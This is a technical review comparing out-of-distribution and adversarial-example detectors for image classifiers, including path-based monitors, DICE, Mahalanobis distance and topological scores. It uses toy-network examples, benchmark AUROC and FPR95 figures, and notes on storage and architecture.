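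The better ranking depends on knowing that the OOD inputs lie to the right. If they were centred on −2, that ranking would do much worse than guessing, while the distance from 0 would still give 85.5%. Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but such an estimate requires an assumption about what that distribution looks like. Distance from the training data is a cautious choice when an operator doesn't know what the OOD inputs will look like.

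Outlier exposure trains a network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for images from a chosen outlier set, which assumes that OOD images will resemble that set. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, it had the best near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100, 88.30%, because its outliers resembled one of the test sets. On far-OOD images it reached 81.41%, compared with 82.92% for the relative Mahalanobis distance. Li and colleagues found that it also reduced accuracy on known classes by over 10% when the appearance of those classes changed.

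### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers

Another objection is that OOD detection has the wrong target, because users mainly need to know whether the classifier's answer is wrong. Suppose the standard ResNet-50, which is 76% accurate, classifies 10,000 images, 100 of which show unknown classes. It gets all 100 wrong, along with about 2,360 of the other 9,900. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the first 100 errors, about 4% of the total.

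The choice of target changes which detector looks best. The table gives average AUROCs from Krumpl and colleagues for three detectors on three tasks.

| Detector | Misclassified against correctly classified ID images | OOD against correctly classified ID images | OOD against misclassified ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.75% | 90.72% | 67.70% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.15% | 89.13% | 83.96% |
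| GRAM | 50.03% | 89.67% | 89.66% |

The usual OOD test combines the last two columns, weighted by the shares of ID images that the network gets right and wrong. On that test, maximum softmax probability has the lowest AUROC, at roughly 85%. But it has the highest AUROC in the first two columns, which matter to a user who wants to reject every wrong answer and keep every correct one. Its AUROC is low in the last column because it is often lower for a misclassified ID image than for an OOD image, and such a user would want to reject both.

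Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's results also favour softmax-based scores for finding mistakes. They follow the protocol of FD-Shifts, a benchmark that treats OOD detection as one part of failure detection. They also cite work on medical images in which no score beat maximum softmax probability across all sources of failure.

The conflict is sharpest when known classes change in appearance. In the full-spectrum test of *OpenOOD v1.5*, the softmax's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet falls from 76.02% to 60.79%. The ID set includes corrupted, restyled and newly collected images. The classifier's accuracy on this set is 54.35%, so it mislabels nearly half of the images that the detector should accept. If the classifier labels a blurred photo of a dog "cat", a warning about that photo counts as a false alarm, although a user would want it.

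One way to avoid this is to count only the network's mistakes, as Hashemi and colleagues did when they evaluated their Gaussian monitor with Monitizer, a tool for tuning and testing runtime monitors. A monitor is then not penalized for accepting a blurred photograph that the network labelled correctly.

Operators still have reasons to detect unfamiliar inputs separately from ordinary mistakes. An operator can estimate the ordinary error rate before deployment by testing the network on labelled ID images, but this estimate doesn't cover unknown classes. The two problems may also need different responses. A second classifier might correct an ordinary mistake, while an unknown object may require human intervention or new training data. For these purposes, GRAM's insensitivity to ordinary mistakes could be an advantage, if its good results hold up.

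Li and colleagues want developers to decide whether a system should handle a changed input or flag it, since a classifier should ideally cope with noisy images or pictures from another hospital. They don't argue for error detection, and they consider it a flaw that softmax-based scores don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, though someone interested only in wrong answers could consider it a strength.

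### Detectors missing from the benchmarks

No path-based monitor is among the 40 methods in OpenOOD v1.5, the 21 in Krumpl and colleagues' study or the 22 in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's. These comparisons also omit the monitors from the runtime-monitoring literature that use on/off patterns or boxes.

This may be partly because OpenOOD gave priority to methods that came from leading machine-learning conferences and journals and had public code that was easy to adapt. Most post-hoc detectors fit OpenOOD's framework because they need only the logits or the penultimate features, while computing an effective path requires the contributions inside every layer it traces.

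Among the benchmarked detectors, those that use several layers are the most similar to path-based monitors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier include none of these, since all 22 of their scores use the outputs or the penultimate features. OpenOOD v1.5 includes GRAM and the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, and both did poorly there. Neither detector records which connections an image used, so their results can't replace a test of path-based monitors.

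## Path-based monitors and activation-based detectors side by side

No large benchmark tests both kinds of detector, so a comparison has to rely on what each kind measures and on a few smaller experiments. The table lists the scores for the four inputs to the small network. P is the ordinary A image, Q gets its whole logit from the wrong feature, R is three times too strong, and S is weak everywhere.

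| Detector | Suspicious if | P | Q | R | S | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | low | 0.982 | 0.982 | above 0.999 | 0.599 | 50% |
| Energy score | low | 4.018 | 4.018 | 12.000 | 1.713 | 50% |
| DICE | low | 4.018 | 0.693 | 12.000 | 1.598 | 67% |
| Functional detector (trajectory) | low | 0.49 | 0.27 | 1.49 | 0.13 | 67% |
| On/off patterns, only 100 stored | high | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 83% |
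| Mahalanobis distance, squared | high | 0.36 | 25.96 | 70.76 | 7.16 | 100% |
| Effective-path similarity | low | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Critical path through h1 and logit A | high | 0.32 | 25.92 | 70.72 | 6.80 | 100% |

The energy score depends on the total evidence for the known classes, wherever it comes from. S has too little evidence and gets a low score, while Q and R pass because Q has the usual amount and R has too much. Effective-path similarity depends on which connections supply most of the logit but not on how much they supply, so it flags only Q. A monitor that used both scores would flag Q and S but still accept R, because excess evidence lowers neither score.

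The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from those of the training images, so it rises when a feature is wrong, too strong or too weak. The critical-path monitor gets almost the same scores because it also measures how far activation values are from their usual range. The path only determines which neurons it measures.

The two perfect AUROCs are largely due to the small network, which has only three features, all uncorrelated and with a known variance. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the plain Mahalanobis distance did much worse than the softmax on a real ResNet-50 with 2,048 features.

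### One product, three summaries

DICE, effective paths and the path statistics of Khaitan and Banerjee all start from each connection's contribution, which is its weight times the activation that enters it.

DICE averages the contributions over the training images and applies one mask to every new image. The effective-path method traces the largest contributions back from the predicted class for each image, and a class path is the union of these image paths. Khaitan and Banerjee apply a threshold and count how often each connection passes it.

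These summaries can disagree about the same data. Suppose a class has ten training images, and a contribution counts as important if it is at least 0.8. (Effective paths use a fraction of each neuron's sum instead, but a fixed cut-off keeps the example short.)

| Connection | Contribution in the ten images | Average | Share of images where it is important | In the union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 in all ten | 1 | 100% | yes |
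| Occasional | 10 in one, 0 in nine | 1 | 10% | yes |
| Faint | 0.5 in all ten | 0.5 | 0% | no |

Only the frequencies distinguish the steady connection from the occasional one, but they don't show that the occasional connection contributes ten times as much when it is active. Both methods that use a threshold drop the faint connection, even though its total contribution is half that of either of the others.

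Thresholds make paths easier to combine, because a union of yes-or-no masks stays the same size however many images are added. Qiu and colleagues point out that the gates in a routing path can take any value from 0 to 10, so a record of many images grows with each one. They also argue that activation values are highly specific to each attack, so a detector trained on them may not detect a new attack.

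Since the weights are fixed, contributions contain no information beyond the activations. The weights determine how much each activation counts, which can help or hurt depending on what the operator wants to detect.

Suppose the small network had a fourth feature, h4, that rises in dim light and has a weight of zero for both classes. An image of class A taken at dusk would have ordinary values for h1, h2 and h3 but an unusual h4. Its Mahalanobis distance would be large, but its path through the final layer would be the same as in daylight. The path is the better monitor if the classifier should work at dusk, and the distance is better if the classifier should reject any change in conditions.

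### What masks and unions lose

An effective path omits both the strength of each contribution and any evidence against the predicted class. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and 0 to the logit for one image, and 6 and −5 for another. The logits are 6 and 1, so with θ = 0.5 the targets are 3 and 0.5. In both cases the path keeps only the connection that contributed 6, although the second image has strong evidence against its label. Zhao and colleagues criticise effective paths as possibly incomplete for this reason, and point to a later method that also traces negative contributions.

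Another problem with taking a union is that, at a fixed threshold, adding training images can make the monitor accept more inputs, but never fewer. Each training image can add connections to the class path but can't remove any, so a new image's similarity to the path either rises or stays the same.

If a fraction f of a class's images use a connection, the chance that n training images have added it to the class path is

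1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In the small network, about 1.2% of A images would add the connection from h3 to A, which Q uses. The chance that the class path includes it is 11% after 10 training images, 70% after 100 and over 99.9% after 1,000. The Mahalanobis detector doesn't have this problem, because a few unusual images among 1,000 barely change the class mean and covariance.

Gan and colleagues found that class paths stay distinct on ImageNet, where no two of the 1,000 classes had a path similarity above 0.44. But even after a path's size levels off at about 100 images, the path can still gain a few rare connections, and these may be the ones an OOD image uses. An engineer could keep only the connections that a minimum share of training images used, but ordinary images with rare paths would then cause more false alarms.

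DICE's averages are less sensitive to single images, but its mask can remove every weight for some classes, so the edited network never predicts them. *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements* (2024) attributes this to ranking all the final layer's connections together and proposes ranking them separately for each class.

This could happen in the small network if A images were four times as common as B images. The connection from h1 to A would contribute 2.92 on average, and the one from h2 to B would contribute 0.88. If DICE kept only one connection, B would have no weights left. An ordinary B image with features (0, 2, 0) would then have an energy score of 0.693 instead of 4.018, and the detector would probably flag it.

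### Do contributions improve on plain activations?

DICE and ReAct both compute an energy score as their final step, but only DICE uses contributions. Sun and Li tested both on the same DenseNet networks. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 was 62.27% for ReAct and 49.72% for DICE. On CIFAR-10, it was 26.55% for plain energy, 26.45% for ReAct and 20.83% for DICE.

Three of the six OOD sets in those tests were cropped or resized versions of larger photographs, so processing artefacts may have affected the results. ReAct did slightly better than DICE on ImageNet, where the tests didn't include these sets. The two methods also edit the network in different ways, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the value of using contributions.

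Sun and Li made a more controlled comparison by dropping 70% of the final layer's weights according to different rules. The table gives the average FPR95 on ImageNet.

| Weights dropped | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None | 58.41% |
| Those with the lowest average contributions (DICE) | 34.75% |
| The smallest weights, ignoring sign | 52.81% |
| Random weights | 76.28% |

Ranking connections by contribution worked much better than ranking them by weight alone. Sun and Li's explanation is that ranking by weight size keeps large negative weights, which can add noise to the logits. They didn't test ranking by average activation alone, so the experiment doesn't measure how much including the weights improves on using activations alone.

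Their theory explains why selecting connections can help. If the contributions to a logit vary independently across OOD images, the variance of the logit is the sum of their variances. Suppose 100 connections each contribute a variance of 0.04. The logit then has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Keeping only ten connections reduces the standard deviation to 0.63, so fewer OOD images get a high logit by chance.

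Dropping connections would not help if it also removed the difference between ID and OOD images. On CIFAR-100, Sun and Li found that the average gap between the two groups' largest logits grew from 6.67 with all the weights to 7.92 with 90% of them dropped.

Neuron activation coverage is a closer test of whether a neuron's influence on the output adds useful information to its activation. Weighting activations by that influence more than halved the method's FPR95 in one ImageNet test. This supports using the weights that lead from a neuron to the output, but the method doesn't trace connections or reduce them to a mask.

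### Masks against activation values

In all 18 of Zhao and colleagues' tests on OOD images, activation values on neurons from effective paths beat effective-path similarity. Their adversarial tests were less one-sided. The table shows the reported AUROCs averaged over the five networks.

| Attack | Effective-path similarity | Activation values on neurons from effective paths |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.2% | 98.4% |
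| PGD | 84.7% | 94.3% |
| JSMA | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 92.9% | 91.2% |
| DeepFool | 90.9% | 88.9% |

Path similarity had the higher AUROC in 11 of the 25 tests. But its average lead on JSMA, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool comes entirely from one network, the ResNet trained on SVHN. Averaged over the other four networks, the two methods differ by less than 0.3 points on each of these attacks.

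The results may differ between attacks because some attacks change the image more than others. FGSM and PGD may alter every pixel, which can shift many activation values. The other three attacks change the image less, so activation values may stay close to their usual range, but a small change in the ranking of contributions can still alter the path.

Path monitors detect adversarial examples, but these results weaken that argument for using them, because detectors that use activation values from the same neurons do about as well or better on most of the networks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masks, because the version with activation values also uses one-class models, one neuron per layer and a vote among 21 sets of neurons. Zhao and colleagues' simplified version of the effective path may also have put path similarity at a disadvantage.

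Whichever kind of detector an operator uses, an attacker who knows how it works can usually weaken it.

### The shape of the activation graph

Some detectors keep the strengths of the contributions but discard which neurons they connect. They treat a layer as a graph, with neurons as nodes and contributions as edge weights. They then describe the graph's shape using persistent homology, a method from topology that records how the graph's parts join up as a threshold changes.

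The Topological Uncertainty score of Lacombe and colleagues is one example. It uses a tree of large contributions, built by going through the connections from strongest to weakest and keeping each one that joins two separate groups of neurons. The small network's final layer has five neurons, so joining them all takes four connections.

| Input | Strengths of the four joining connections | Distance from the average A image |
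|---|---|---|
| Average A image | 3.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0 |
| P, an ordinary A image | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 |
| Q, active only in h3 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 |
| R, far too strong in h1 | 12, 0, 0, 0 | 8.4 |
| S, weak everywhere | 1, 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 2.6 |

The topological score separates R and S from P but doesn't separate Q from P, while effective-path similarity separates only Q. Both start from the same contributions, but the topological score keeps their strengths and the effective path keeps their locations. A detector needs both strengths and locations to catch Q, R and S.

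The topological score retains the strengths, but it still wasn't a strong detector on real images. Lacombe and colleagues compared it with maximum softmax probability rather than with a distance computed from the same activations, so their results don't show whether building a graph helped.

*Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the idea to Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The same image can produce many activation graphs, one for each set of weights drawn from those distributions. The method measures how much the persistent homology varies between these graphs and uses the result in a statistical test for distribution shift. An ordinary trained classifier has only one set of weights, so an engineer couldn't simply add this method to it.

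### What a path tells an engineer

An effective path lists the connections that led to a network's answer. Accuracy dropped as soon as Qiu and colleagues started switching off parts of these paths, which suggests that the paths include connections the network needs. Comparing an image's path with its class path at each layer also shows where the two differ, which could help someone investigate a false alarm or a successful attack.

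Activation-based detectors can provide some of this information too. Q's squared Mahalanobis distance of 25.96 is the sum of 12.96 from h1, 0.04 from h2 and 12.96 from h3. An engineer can see that h1 is missing and h3 is too strong. The distance doesn't show how an unusual feature affected the answer, whereas the path shows that h3 supplied the logit for A. The distance is also harder to divide among features when they are correlated.

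A full path can be too large to inspect by hand, though. ResNet-50 performs about 4 billion multiplications per image, and each corresponds to one connection because every position in a convolutional layer counts separately. Even a path with a small share of these connections could contain millions of entries.

### Data, memory, time and architecture

The next table compares the practical requirements of the main detectors. All of them also need ID images to set the alarm threshold. The storage figures are for a ResNet-50 with the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

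| Detector | Data needed | Storage | Extra work per image | Convolutional networks and transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | None beyond the threshold | None | Almost none | Runs on both, since it uses only the logits |
| ReAct | ID activations, and noise images to choose the clipping level | One number | Recalculate the final layer | Results vary widely on both |
| DICE | Training images, and a validation step to choose how many weights to drop | About 0.3 MB for the mask | Recalculate the final layer | Worse than plain energy on ViT-B/16 |
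| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | Labelled training images | About 25 MB | One distance per class | Runs on both, usually better with normalised features |
| Nearest neighbours | Training images | About 10 GB | Search the stored features | Runs on both |
| Effective paths | Correctly classified training images, and adversarial examples to weight the layers | Up to 500 GB for uncompressed masks of the full network | 0.83 seconds for the last layers, 68 for all | Tested on convolutional networks |
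| Critical detection paths | Training images and examples of anomalies | 21 one-class models per class | Evaluate 21 small models | Tested on convolutional networks |

The 500 GB figure assumes one bit for each of 4 billion connections in each of 1,000 classes. Compression would reduce it considerably, because each class uses only a fraction of the connections. Gan and colleagues' Ptolemy stores neurons instead of connections. ResNet-50 has roughly 11 million neurons, so uncompressed masks for all the classes would take about 1.4 GB.

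Tracing also needs temporary memory to store the contributions. Ptolemy can reduce this to about 18 MB on a ResNet18 by recalculating only the contributions that lead to important neurons. Its fastest method added 2% to AlexNet's running time on a simulated chip.

Tracing only the last few layers reduces storage and time, apparently with little loss of accuracy on adversarial examples. Sun and colleagues, who introduced ReAct, found that clipping activations worked best at the penultimate layer, because activations in early layers looked more alike for ID and OOD images. But early layers helped other detectors recognise unusual textures, so a monitor that traces only the last few layers might miss some far-OOD images that one tracing every layer would catch.

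Activation-based detectors are easier to apply to a new architecture, although they don't always work well on it. ReAct, for example, also lowered the average FPR95 on ImageNet from 62.39% to 45.02% with the smaller MobileNet-v2, but its results on transformers were inconsistent. An engineer can find such failures with little effort because the method needs only the penultimate features and the final layer.

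Adapting a path monitor to a transformer takes more work. Training fixes the weight of each connection in a convolutional or fully connected layer, but an attention layer calculates from each image how strongly each patch draws on every other patch. The designer of a path monitor therefore has to decide how to divide credit between a patch's content and the attention it receives. Khaitan and Banerjee leave both convolutional and attention layers to future work, and their measurements on ViT-B/32 cover only its final layer.
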